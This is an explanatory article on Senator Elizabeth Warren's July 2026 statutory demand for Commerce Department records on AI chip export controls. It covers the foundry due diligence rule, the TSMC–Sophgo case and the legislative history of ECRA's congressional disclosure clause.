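# Elizabeth Warren's statutory demand for records on AI chip export enforcement to China

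## The demand and the export controls behind it

In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) to demand the Commerce Department's records on its export controls for artificial-intelligence chips. She wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who leads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, and asked for the records by August 7, 2026. Under ECRA, BIS controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The act also makes export-control information available to a congressional committee at the request of its chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). Warren was the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees ECRA.

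Her letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in full, concerns a gap that she believes the Commerce Department opened by accident. In January 2025 BIS issued two rules a day apart. The AI Diffusion Rule extended license requirements for advanced AI chips to nearly the whole world, and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule told chip manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless specified checks showed otherwise. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Warren argues that this removed the license requirement on which the manufacturers' rule depended, so a company such as TSMC in Taiwan might ship advanced chips to an unvetted buyer in a third country without seeking a license. She quotes a June 2026 Politico Pro article's claim that the gap "may be allowing" an unknown number of chips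 to reach Beijing, which does not establish that any did. The six categories of records she requested would bear on that question, since they include what BIS told companies about the rule and what manufacturers reported back.

The letter is dated July 17, 2026, but Warren announced it on July 23 in a Senate Banking Committee press release, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), where she said she had sent it "today". She later cited it as a letter of July 23. Kessler therefore had 21 days to answer from the date on the letter, or 15 from the announcement. Some indexes misdate the press release to November 12, 2026, so the July letter could be confused with a separate one of November 11, 2026, in which Warren and Senator Chris Coons asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve records about exports of Nvidia's chips.

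### Why the United States restricts AI chips

The chips at issue are processors fast enough to train and run large AI systems, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes two reasons US officials have given for restricting them since 2018: to keep the American lead in advanced chips and the computing they make possible, and to slow China's progress, including in defense and intelligence. Officials worry especially about what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, a set of policies for turning commercial technology to military use. If those policies work as intended, a chip sold to a civilian Chinese company cannot be counted on to stay in civilian hands.

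The first Trump administration mostly restricted exports to specific companies. It put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics maker, and other companies on the Entity List, a BIS register of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send listed goods without a license. In October 2022 the Biden administration added controls based on the technology and the destination country, so chips above certain performance thresholds needed a license for export to China regardless of the buyer. Nvidia responded by slowing the link between processors on its flagship chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS restricted those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the new limits.

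In 2025 the second Trump administration first required a license for the H20, then approved its sale to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Supporters of looser controls told Congress that sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers and that bans push China to build its own industry. Opponents answered that sales relieve the shortages the controls are meant to create, and the Congressional Research Service noted that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway. Warren's demand does not depend on which side is right, because her complaint is that the government may be failing to enforce restrictions that remain in effect.

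### What an export license is

An export license is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer for a particular use. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues and enforces, set the detailed rules for dual-use goods. Arms fall under a separate law. Presidents kept the EAR in force under emergency powers for nearly a quarter-century until 2018, when Congress gave the regulations a permanent statutory basis in ECRA and left the system largely unchanged.

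An exporter first classifies the item. The classification, destination, buyer and intended use together determine whether the sale needs a license. If it does, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the application (often with conditions), deny it, or return it without action. A license requirement is therefore not a ban. Between November 2020 and April 2021, when Huawei was already on the Entity List, BIS approved 113 licenses for sales to it, worth $61.4 billion, and returned 48 applications without action, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The outcome depends heavily on the standard that officials apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. Those chips still require a license,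 but getting one is presumably easier.

Even when BIS would approve a sale, the license requirement also forces the seller to tell the government who the buyer is before the goods ship, which matters for Warren's argument. Without it, BIS has to rely on the seller's own diligence or a later investigation to learn of a suspicious sale.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Most of the chips in this dispute never pass through the United States on their way to a customer. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the buyer may be in Singapore or Malaysia. The United States controls such sales through the foreign direct product rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A foreign-made item located abroad is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the factory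 that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself such a product. The United States claims authority over a Taiwanese chip because the tools or know-how used to make it came from controlled technology.

This covers almost all advanced chips. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a scholarly account of the October 2022 rule, explains that every high-end chip in the world has a direct or indirect American connection, and that China had no substitutes of equal quality. BIS had first tried the approach on one company, Huawei. In 2020 it extended the rule to chips that foreign manufacturers made for Huawei with US technology, software or equipment, which cut into Huawei's supply from TSMC without restricting other Chinese customers. The 2022 controls then applied the same approach to advanced computing generally.

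When an item is subject to the EAR, the regulations apply to it, but the exporter must still determine whether a particular sale needs a license, given the buyer and country. BIS notes that not all such transactions do. Warren's argument is mostly about this second step. She contends that the foundry rule sets out how manufacturers should treat a chip but "does not itself require export licenses."

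Foreign manufacturers take the rule seriously. Reuters reported in April 2025, in an article Warren cites, that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more after a US investigation. When BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, TSMC called a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below (smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing) unless the customer got a US license, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

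### Foundries, packaging companies and front companies

Few companies that design advanced chips also manufacture them. Nvidia, AMD and Apple send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is TSMC. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging company then tests the finished silicon and turns it into a usable part, which for AI processors often includes joining it to stacks of fast memory. BIS calls these packaging firms "outsourced assembly and test" companies, or OSATs, and the foundry rule also covers them because they handle the chip before it reaches the customer. Some foundries do their own advanced packaging.

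A foundry knows which chip design it is making and which customer ordered it, but it may not know whom the customer is working for. A front company can use this gap to order chips in its own name for a buyer who could not lawfully order them. Export-control officials call it diversion when controlled goods reach a forbidden user through an intermediary. According to Warren, Huawei used a shell company this way to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC, and BIS wrote the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025 in response.

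Diversion also happens further down the supply chain, when someone legally buys finished chips and then passes them on. In a letter about Nvidia's sales to China, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, lawmakers cited a Chinese smuggling network that the Justice Department said in December 2025 it had shut down. Checks on resellers and data centers can interrupt this kind of smuggling because it depends on a supply of someone else's chips. The Huawei scheme calls for a different defense, stopping the order at the foundry, because a company with its own chip design still needs a factory to make it. Warren's July demand is chiefly about foundries.

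### What a ranking member can ordinarily do

The Senate Banking Committee (the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs) handles export controls as well as finance. It also vets nominees for senior posts at BIS. According to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026), a nominee for assistant secretary for export administration appeared before the committee and its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, in the same week that Warren published her letter.

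The majority party controls such a committee. The chair decides which hearings to hold, and a ranking member acting alone cannot issue a subpoena. A ranking member therefore relies mostly on persuasion and publicity, by questioning witnesses at hearings the chair has called, publishing staff reports, and sending questions to officials. Officials are free to ignore those questions, though doing so does them some political harm.

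Warren sent a letter of that ordinary kind on July 29, 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She put five groups of questions to Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, with answers due by August 12. She asked how many employees had left BIS, why license applications were taking an average of 62 days, up from 38 in 2023, and why the agency had nearly stopped adding companies to the Entity List. Both letters refer to her post and to the committee's oversight of ECRA in almost the same words. But on July 17 she asked for documents and cited the disclosure clause as the reason the department had to provide them, while on July 29 she asked largely for explanations and did not invoke the clause. If her reading is right, the clause gives the senior member of the minority a right to information without the chair's consent, which the position otherwise lacks.

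### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
- January 16, 2025: BIS publishes the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
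- May 13, 2025: Commerce announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump says he will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.
- December 22, 2025: Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks use the disclosure clause to demand records on the H200 decision by January 12, 2026, as the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025) announces.
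- January 15, 2026: BIS adopts case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China.
- After February 25, 2026: Warren and Meeks, in *Warren, Meeks Statement on Trump Administration's Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales*, confirm that Commerce has supplied license information, nearly two months late.
- May 31, 2026: BIS issues guidance that advanced chips need a license when the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.
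- June 8, 2026: Two senators, one from each party, urge tighter rules for foundries, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).
- June 17, 2026: BIS publishes answers to common questions about the May 31 guidance.
- July 14, 2026: Kessler testifies before the House Foreign Affairs Committee.
- July 17, 2026: Date on Warren's letter to Kessler.
- July 23, 2026: Warren publishes the letter.
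- July 29, 2026: Warren sends Lutnick and Kessler the separate letter on staffing and delays at BIS.
- August 7, 2026: Warren's deadline for the records.
- November 11, 2026: Warren and Coons ask three offices to preserve records and to confirm by November 17 that they have issued the instructions, in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).
- November 15, 2026: BIS announces a new chip rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).
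- November 19, 2026: The rule takes effect; it rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the foundry rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- December 2026: The public comment period on the rule is still open, with a closing date of January 19, 2027.

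## The law that lets a ranking member ask for export records

Warren's demand rests on a single sentence in 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), "Confidentiality of information", which is part of the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*. The subsection requires Commerce to withhold from the public most of what it learns about exports, but its disclosure clause, § 4820(h)(2)(B)(i), requires Commerce to open the same records to Congress. A committee that receives a company's confidential material must then keep it secret too, unless the full committee decides otherwise.

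### What Commerce must keep from the public

Paragraph (1) of the subsection lets the government withhold information obtained under ECRA only as far as a statute permits, but it requires the government to withhold most licensing and enforcement records. This rule covers whatever BIS receives or gathers in connection with a license application, a reporting requirement, an enforcement activity or its other operations under the act. Congress's examples include license applications, the licenses themselves, companies' requests for advisory opinions (BIS's views on how the rules apply to a case), BIS's replies, license determinations, and evidence from investigations. The Secretary of Commerce can make such material public only after determining that release is in the national interest.

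A chipmaker's application shows who its customers are, what they are buying and what they plan to do with it. Its competitors would like to have this information, and companies would presumably tell BIS less if they expected their answers to become public.

### What Commerce must give Congress

Paragraph (2) first provides that nothing in the section authorizes withholding information from Congress or from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The disclosure clause that follows applies to "any information obtained at any time" under the export statute of 1979, the EAR or ECRA, including any report or license application that those laws require.

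A license application or a manufacturer's required report plainly qualifies. Documents that BIS wrote itself are a harder case, but the wording of paragraph (1) suggests that they can qualify too, because Congress listed BIS's replies to advisory-opinion requests and its license determinations as examples of information "submitted or obtained". The department could still argue that it never "obtained" its own memo, since in ordinary usage an agency obtains what somebody else gives it. Internal drafts are not on the list, so Warren's request for drafts of a guidance document has weaker support than her request for foundries' quarterly reports.

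Warren and Rep. Gregory Meeks had already interpreted the clause fairly broadly in their December 2025 demand. The announcement from Meeks's office said the clause covers license approvals, the conditions attached to them and the evidence behind a licensing decision. Commerce eventually supplied license information, so it has at least not treated licensing records as off limits to ranking members.

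The clause on disclosure to Congress has no exception for open investigations or intelligence. Paragraph (3), which directs federal agencies to share export information with each other, does protect intelligence and law-enforcement sources and methods. The lack of similar protection in the clause on Congress makes it harder for Commerce to withhold a file from a committee on those grounds. But the opening words of paragraph (2) rule out only section 4820 itself as a reason for withholding. The department might still be able to rely on something else, such as executive privilege, the president's claimed constitutional power to keep some internal advice from Congress.

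### Which committees qualify, and who may ask

The information goes to a committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction", which the subsection does not define. In the next section of the code, § 4821(c), Congress required the president to notify Senate Banking, Warren's committee, and House Foreign Affairs before amending the EAR. It would be hard to argue that her committee lacks jurisdiction over regulations whose amendments the president must explain to it. In *When Congress Seeks Cos.' Nonpublic Info From Regulators*, a lawyers' guide to such statutes, Baugh, Cooke and Heller (2022) note that such phrases are often undefined, and assume that the committees overseeing an agency's operations have the clearest claim to jurisdiction.

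Either the chair or the ranking member may make the request without the other's consent, a committee vote, or a stated reason. Michael McCaul, a Republican chair, quoted the clause to BIS in a January 2023 letter posted by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023). Congress set no time limit for the answer, so Warren set the August 7 deadline herself.

The subsection also does not require BIS to warn a company before handing over its records, so a foundry whose reports fell within Warren's demand might learn of it only from her press release. By contrast, according to Baugh and colleagues, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must notify an affected business immediately when a committee asks for its trade secrets, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must give written notice, with a copy of the request, before it discloses anything.

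### What the committee may publish

The sentence after the disclosure clause bars any committee, subcommittee or individual member from disclosing information submitted on a confidential basis unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Warren can therefore request the records on her own, but to publish confidential material from them she would need the committee's agreement, presumably by majority vote, and Republicans hold the majority.

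If BIS gave Warren a foundry's quarterly report, she could study it, use it to draft legislation and ask officials better questions, but she could not publish it. The restriction may not cover everything she requested. The phrase "submitted on a confidential basis" most naturally describes what companies send to BIS, while a letter from BIS telling the industry that a rule was no longer in force would be BIS's own statement. A company could still object if the letter revealed something about its business.

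Companies have had little success in getting courts to add further protection. In *Exxon Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), which Baugh and colleagues recount, Exxon tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving the company's confidential records to a Senate subcommittee without an assurance that only a majority vote could make them public. The federal appeals court in Washington refused, saying that without an immediate threat of illegal disclosure, it had to assume that committees would handle such data responsibly. For export records, Congress has already written a safeguard much like the one Exxon wanted into the statute.

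### The Arab boycott reports of 1975

The combination of access and secrecy goes back to a dispute over trade with Israel. Arab governments were boycotting companies that did business there, and they asked American exporters for information to help enforce the boycott. US regulations required exporters to report these requests to the Commerce Department. In 1975 a House subcommittee led by John Moss, a California Democrat, asked for the reports while investigating whether American firms had gone along with the boycott.

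Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused. He relied on section 7(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1969, under which no official could "publish or disclose" confidential export information unless the head of the department determined that withholding it was contrary to the national interest. The section did not mention Congress, but Morton took it to cover everyone outside the executive branch. He also argued that naming the firms would expose them to economic retaliation even if they had ignored the boycott. Fisher (2004) recounts in *The Politics of Executive Privilege* that the subcommittee then issued a subpoena on July 28. On September 4 Attorney General Edward Levi advised Morton that the subpoena did not override section 7(c), reasoning that secrecy statutes are "presumptively binding" even against congressional committees. Moss replied at a hearing that Congress could not have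 surrendered its oversight powers by implication. On November 11 the subcommittee voted 10 to 5 to find Morton in contempt.

White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Arab Boycott* (1975) file show that Morton and Moss also disagreed about whether the reports should stay confidential. The day after the vote, a White House aide listed five options that a colleague was preparing for Morton, ranging from "Surrender" to "Stonewall it". The colleague favored giving Moss the reports in confidence, while admitting that this was "tantamount to sending a press release to the Washington Post". Morton made that offer on November 24. Moss turned it down, objecting that a promise of secrecy would stop the subcommittee from passing evidence to prosecutors and would place unconstitutional limits on Congress. Morton answered that the Justice Department had already seen the reports,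 and that other congressional investigators, including Senators Henry Jackson and Frank Church, had accepted export records in confidence without complaint.

By then Morton was willing to hand over the reports, but the two sides disagreed about who would set the terms. On December 3, Timothy Wirth and John Heinz, two members of the full committee, proposed that the subcommittee receive the reports in closed session under House rules, which barred publication unless the subcommittee voted for it. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that Morton accepted and that the full committee approved the arrangement 12 to 0. A Commerce spokesman estimated that there were 12,000 to 15,000 reports, going back to November 1970.

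Morton had insisted throughout that he was interpreting a statute and not claiming executive privilege. Congress could therefore answer his objection by rewriting the statute. That would not resolve a privilege claim, which rests on the Constitution. President Gerald Ford made such a claim on November 14, 1975, over State Department recommendations on covert operations that another House committee had subpoenaed from Henry Kissinger.

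### How Congress changed the wording

Levi's advice on another set of documents showed how much depended on the wording of each law. On November 12, the day after the contempt vote against Morton, he told David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, to give the same subcommittee some letters about hospital accreditation. A secrecy provision covered those letters too, but Levi read its phrase "on a confidential basis" as permitting disclosure to Congress.

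Congress settled the matter for export records in June 1977 with section 113 of the *Export Administration Amendments of 1977*. It provided that nothing in the export act authorized withholding information from Congress, and that any committee or subcommittee of appropriate jurisdiction could have such information "upon request". Under section 7(c), the head of the department had decided on publication by judging whether secrecy was contrary to the national interest. The amendment gave that judgment to the full committee for material in Congress's hands. This was close to the Wirth–Heinz compromise, except that a subcommittee could no longer release confidential material on its own vote.

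The change covered only export law. Fisher reports that in 1978 the Justice Department relied on Levi's opinion again, this time to justify keeping drug companies' trade secrets from a House subcommittee. Its lawyers argued that a secrecy statute binds committees unless Congress has clearly expressed an intent to exempt them. About a hundred provisions of federal law could then be read the same way, but the export statute now contained that clear expression of intent.

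When Congress replaced the 1969 act two years later, it carried the language into section 12(c) of *Public Law 96-72*, the Export Administration Act of 1979. It widened the clause to "all information obtained at any time" under that act or earlier export-control acts, so the clause also covered older files. The 1979 text still did not specify who could make a request on a committee's behalf.

Ranking members gained the power to request export records on December 29, 1981, when the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1981* became law. Section 5 made information available at the request of "the chairman or ranking minority member". It also extended the ban on disclosure to each "member thereof", where earlier versions had bound only the committee or subcommittee. The act contains no explanation for either addition. Republicans controlled the Senate that year and Democrats the House, so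 both parties had ranking members who could use the new power.

That wording stayed almost unchanged until 2018, although the 1979 act itself had lapsed and export controls rested on emergency powers. According to a note to the U.S. Code's *§ 4614. Enforcement* (2017), Congress declared in December 2014 that the confidentiality provisions of section 12(c) had been in effect since August 2001, and extended them for another four years. ECRA became law in August 2018, about four months before that extension was due to expire.

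In ECRA, Congress kept the roles of the chair and the ranking member but rewrote the description of the records. The clause now names the 1979 act "as continued in effect" under emergency powers, and it names the EAR separately. These additions presumably block the argument that the clause did not cover information BIS collected during the lapse because no export statute authorized the collection. They also help Warren directly, since the foundry reports and license applications she wants are submitted under the EAR. Her letter quotes the clause only as it applies to those regulations.

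### Why it matters that Congress named the ranking member

If the clause still offered information "upon request to any committee", Commerce could probably have required Warren to get her chairman's signature. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, had reasoned that way about the Privacy Act of 1974. That act forbids agencies to disclose personal records without the subject's consent, but one exception permits disclosure to either house of Congress or, on matters within its jurisdiction, to any committee or subcommittee.

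In 2001 the ranking member of the Senate Finance Committee asked the Treasury Department for information protected by the Privacy Act, and the Treasury asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether it could comply. The office advised that it could not in *Application of Privacy Act Congressional-Disclosure Exception to Disclosures to Ranking Minority Members* (2001). It reasoned that each house conducts most of its oversight by delegating authority to committees, which act through their chairs or by their own decisions. A ranking member generally cannot make a request for the committee or officially receive information on its behalf, so giving a record to that person is not giving it to the committee, even if the record goes through the committee's clerk. The Treasury could disclose the information if the chair gave permission or if the ranking member had been specifically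 delegated authority.

The 2001 opinion does not discuss export law, but its reasoning shows what the 1981 amendment accomplished. The Privacy Act names only committees, which left the office to decide who could act for a committee. Congress settled that question in the export statute by naming the ranking member as someone whose request triggers disclosure. That is at least as explicit as the delegation the office said would be enough.

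The opinion does leave Commerce a smaller argument, that it can insist on delivering the records to the Banking Committee as a whole, where the chairman's staff would also see them. Warren writes in her letter that the department must provide information when a ranking member requests it, but the statute makes the information available "to a committee". The argument is much weaker as a reason to deliver nothing, because ranking members would then have a right to request records that no one had a duty to provide.

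The executive branch has since hardened its position on requests not backed by a statute like ECRA. The Department of Justice's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight of the Executive* (2017) advised that ranking members have no authority to conduct oversight unless their house or committee delegates it to them, and that agencies may choose whether to answer their requests. The department's *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019) was somewhat gentler in tone. It said agencies could give such requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration", but it reserved the formal process of negotiation and accommodation for committees, subcommittees and their chairs.

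Members of both parties dislike this doctrine. Grassley, the Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to President Trump in 2017 that the opinion was "nonsense", because members who are not chairs still need information to do their constitutional work. The American Constitution Society (2026), a progressive legal group, disputes the office's argument that minority requests cannot lead to a subpoena because only chairs can issue one unilaterally. The society replies that the House and Senate have authorized two processes for issuing subpoenas. Warren's case does not depend on either criticism, because she argues that Congress has already legislated an exception for export records.

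Congress has written similar exceptions elsewhere. According to Baugh and colleagues, the Consumer Product Safety Commission may disclose certain information when a chair or ranking member requests it in writing. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* provision on chemical weapons is worded almost the same as ECRA, while the Federal Trade Commission's statutes refer only to committees. Because the statutes differ in this way, ECRA's mention of ranking members is hard to dismiss as loose drafting.

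### Other ways to get the records

The disclosure clause is one of several ways to get information that BIS holds. They differ in who can use them and how far they oblige the department to answer.

| Route | Who can use it | Is Commerce obliged to answer? | Example of what it could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure clause | Chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction | Yes, for information obtained under the export laws | A foundry's license application, including the buyer's name |
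| Ordinary oversight letter | Any member of Congress | Not for individual members, in the executive branch's view | A staff briefing on BIS's plans for the foundry rule |
| Committee subpoena | The committee, or a chair with delegated power | Yes, subject to claims such as executive privilege | Emails among BIS officials about the non-enforcement decision |
| Freedom-of-information request | Anyone | Yes, except for exempt records | Figures on how many employees have left BIS |

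The briefing in the table is a real request from the Select Committee (2026) letter, in which the chair of the House China committee asked BIS for a staff-level briefing by August 31 on its plans to clarify the same foundry rule. Such a letter is more likely to succeed when it comes from a chair than from a ranking member, because the executive branch thinks it should try to accommodate a chair's requests. An ordinary letter can also ask officials to explain a decision or predict what they will do next, whereas the disclosure clause covers only information that already exists.

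Paragraph (1) of the confidentiality subsection would be an obstacle to a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records. The act exempts records that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and ECRA invokes that exemption for licensing and enforcement material. In a case under the earlier law, published by Justia, a requester named Lessner asked who held certain export licenses. Commerce refused, saying that companies had supplied the information under assurances of confidentiality and that the names, combined with other available facts, could reveal competitively significant information. Warren would need roughly the same information about the buyers of advanced chips.

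In another decision on Justia, the federal appeals court in Washington held that section 7(c), the provision Morton had used against Congress, was too loosely worded to qualify export records for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. Congress later named that exemption in the confidentiality rule, first in 2014 and again in ECRA. The export statute therefore gives the committees in charge a nearly unqualified right to licensing files, while the public has almost none.

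Without the disclosure clause, a ranking member would be in much the same position as Lessner. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not justify withholding information from Congress, but Baugh and colleagues note that the Justice Department reads this as covering only requests from committee chairs. The American Constitution Society describes the resulting policy as limiting minority members to information that is already public or available to anyone under the act. Very little information about export licenses falls into either category.

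A subpoena reaches further than the disclosure clause because a committee can use it to compel testimony and to seek records from people outside the government. When Levi told Mathews to release the hospital letters in 1975, he noted that the subcommittee could have subpoenaed them from the organization that wrote them. With a subpoena, the Banking Committee could ask a chip company for its correspondence about a suspicious order, including anything the company never sent to BIS. The disclosure clause covers only what the government has already obtained.

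The minority has one other statutory tool of this kind, but it belongs to different committees. Under 5 U.S.C. § 2954, any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five members of the Senate's Homeland Security Committee can ask an agency for information on matters within their committee's jurisdiction. House Democrats used it to seek the Trump Organization's financial records from the General Services Administration, which had leased the company a building for a Washington hotel. They received the records after a court fight.

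## How the foundry rule depends on a worldwide license requirement

BIS wrote the Foundry Due Diligence Rule after a TSMC chip was found in a Huawei AI processor. The rule makes it harder for a customer to pass off a powerful AI chip as an ordinary one, but another part of the regulations determines whether the foundry needs a license to ship that chip to a given country.

### The TSMC and Huawei case

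TSMC had made the chip for Sophgo, a chip designer based in China. The research firm TechInsights linked the chip to Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, and TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to TelecomLead. Huawei was on the Entity List at the time. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

The Commerce Department is investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, which could lead to a penalty of $1 billion or more. An April 2025 Reuters report on the investigation, reprinted in The Star as *TSMC could face US$1bil or more fine from US probe, sources say* (2025), relied on two anonymous sources. Taiwan News noted that export regulations allow a penalty of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction, so a $1 billion penalty would imply at least $500 million in sales. The government might start with a charging letter, a formal statement of the alleged violations, according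 to PC Gamer's *TSMC might have to fork over $1 billion to the US*.

Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the investigation would end. As of December 2026, neither Commerce nor TSMC appears to have announced a charge or a settlement, and Warren's July 2026 letter still cites the April 2025 report.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, gave the most specific estimate of volume. He told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and "likely ended up with Huawei". Claims Journal also carried the figure in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The figure is an outside estimate of how many chips TSMC made, and where they went is an inference. Warren's letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, is less carefully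 worded. It first refers to "potentially millions" of chips but later drops the qualifier.

The match between the two chips is the best-supported part of the account. Verdict reported that BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, but BIS can list a company without proving that it broke the law. No court or agency appears to have publicly found that Sophgo was buying for Huawei, or that TSMC should have known. Warren presents the scheme as established and calls the intermediary a "shell entity", although Reuters described Sophgo as a design company.

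The Bureau of Industry and Security explained its reasons for the foundry rule without naming Huawei or Sophgo. It wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical", and that it had seen persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

### Which chips a foundry must presume are controlled

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered entries, and the most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090.a. The entry covers any chip that scores at least 4,800 on a measure called total processing performance, or that scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density of at least 5.92.

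Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The regulations define it as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each of these calculations as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, just enough to be controlled. Performance density is this score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

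A foundry may not know either number. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the finished product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked fast memory that AI processors use. BIS later concluded that this was not enough, because a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip just under 50 billion transistors and have a different company package it into a more powerful product. The foundry's contract might not allow it to analyze the design file, and even with the file it could struggle to work out the chip's performance.

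BIS therefore switched to criteria that manufacturers can check themselves. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a if it was made at the 16/14-nanometer generation or below, or if its transistors are "non-planar", meaning they stand up from the silicon surface. It must also presume that the chip is for data centers. 3A090.a excludes chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centers, so without the second presumption a customer could claim that a mid-range chip was meant for something else.

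The presumption is much broader than the problem it is meant to solve, because companies also use these manufacturing processes to make phone and laptop processors. It applies only to foundries and packaging companies. Anyone else who ships a finished chip classifies it by its actual performance.

### How a foundry can overcome the presumption

One way is to rely on a designer that the US government trusts. The list of 33 approved designers that BIS published with the rule includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, as well as Boeing and the payments company Block. If an approved designer states in a datasheet or other attestation that its chip falls below the 3A090.a limits, the foundry can accept that statement. The designer's status does not exempt a chip that is above the limits, so Nvidia's most powerful AI processors remain controlled.

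A foundry can also rely on an attestation from an "authorized" designer, a company that BIS has not individually vetted. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and members of international export-control arrangements. It must have no location or ultimate parent company in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. It must also agree to give the foundry certain information to pass on to BIS. According to BIS, companies in the eligible countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most business could continue without a license.

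BIS meant this second status to be temporary. After April 13, 2026, a designer would have to apply for approved status to remain authorized, and the authorization would then last only 180 days. Six days before that deadline, BIS (2026) moved it to December 31, 2026.

If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry has to rely on the chip's transistor count. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can make the same attestation. BIS initially approved 24 such companies, including TSMC, less than three months before Reuters reported that TSMC might face a $1 billion penalty.

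For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text does not mention 2028, presumably by oversight.

A manufacturer estimates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a chip of 400 square millimeters would count as having 40 billion, even if the designer left part of it empty. In close cases, the manufacturer can use the design file to get a more exact figure. The rule adds up the transistors on all the advanced logic chips in a package, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a 40-billion-transistor processor into two chips.

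Apart from these routes, the customer's own assurance is not enough. This is the main change since Sophgo placed its orders.

### What foundries must report to BIS

Foundries must send BIS a report every quarter on the chips they make for authorized designers. The report lists the designer's name, address and contact person, the names of the products and the quantity sold. The first report was due on May 31, 2025.

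Each report also includes a form with the foundry's answers to 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer. Some help establish whether the company is real, such as whether it lacks a website or has a phone number from a different country than its address. Others cover whether its managers overlap with those of a restricted company, whether it has ordered more chips than a company of its size would need, and whether it is paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a warning sign that it must investigate before going ahead with the sale.

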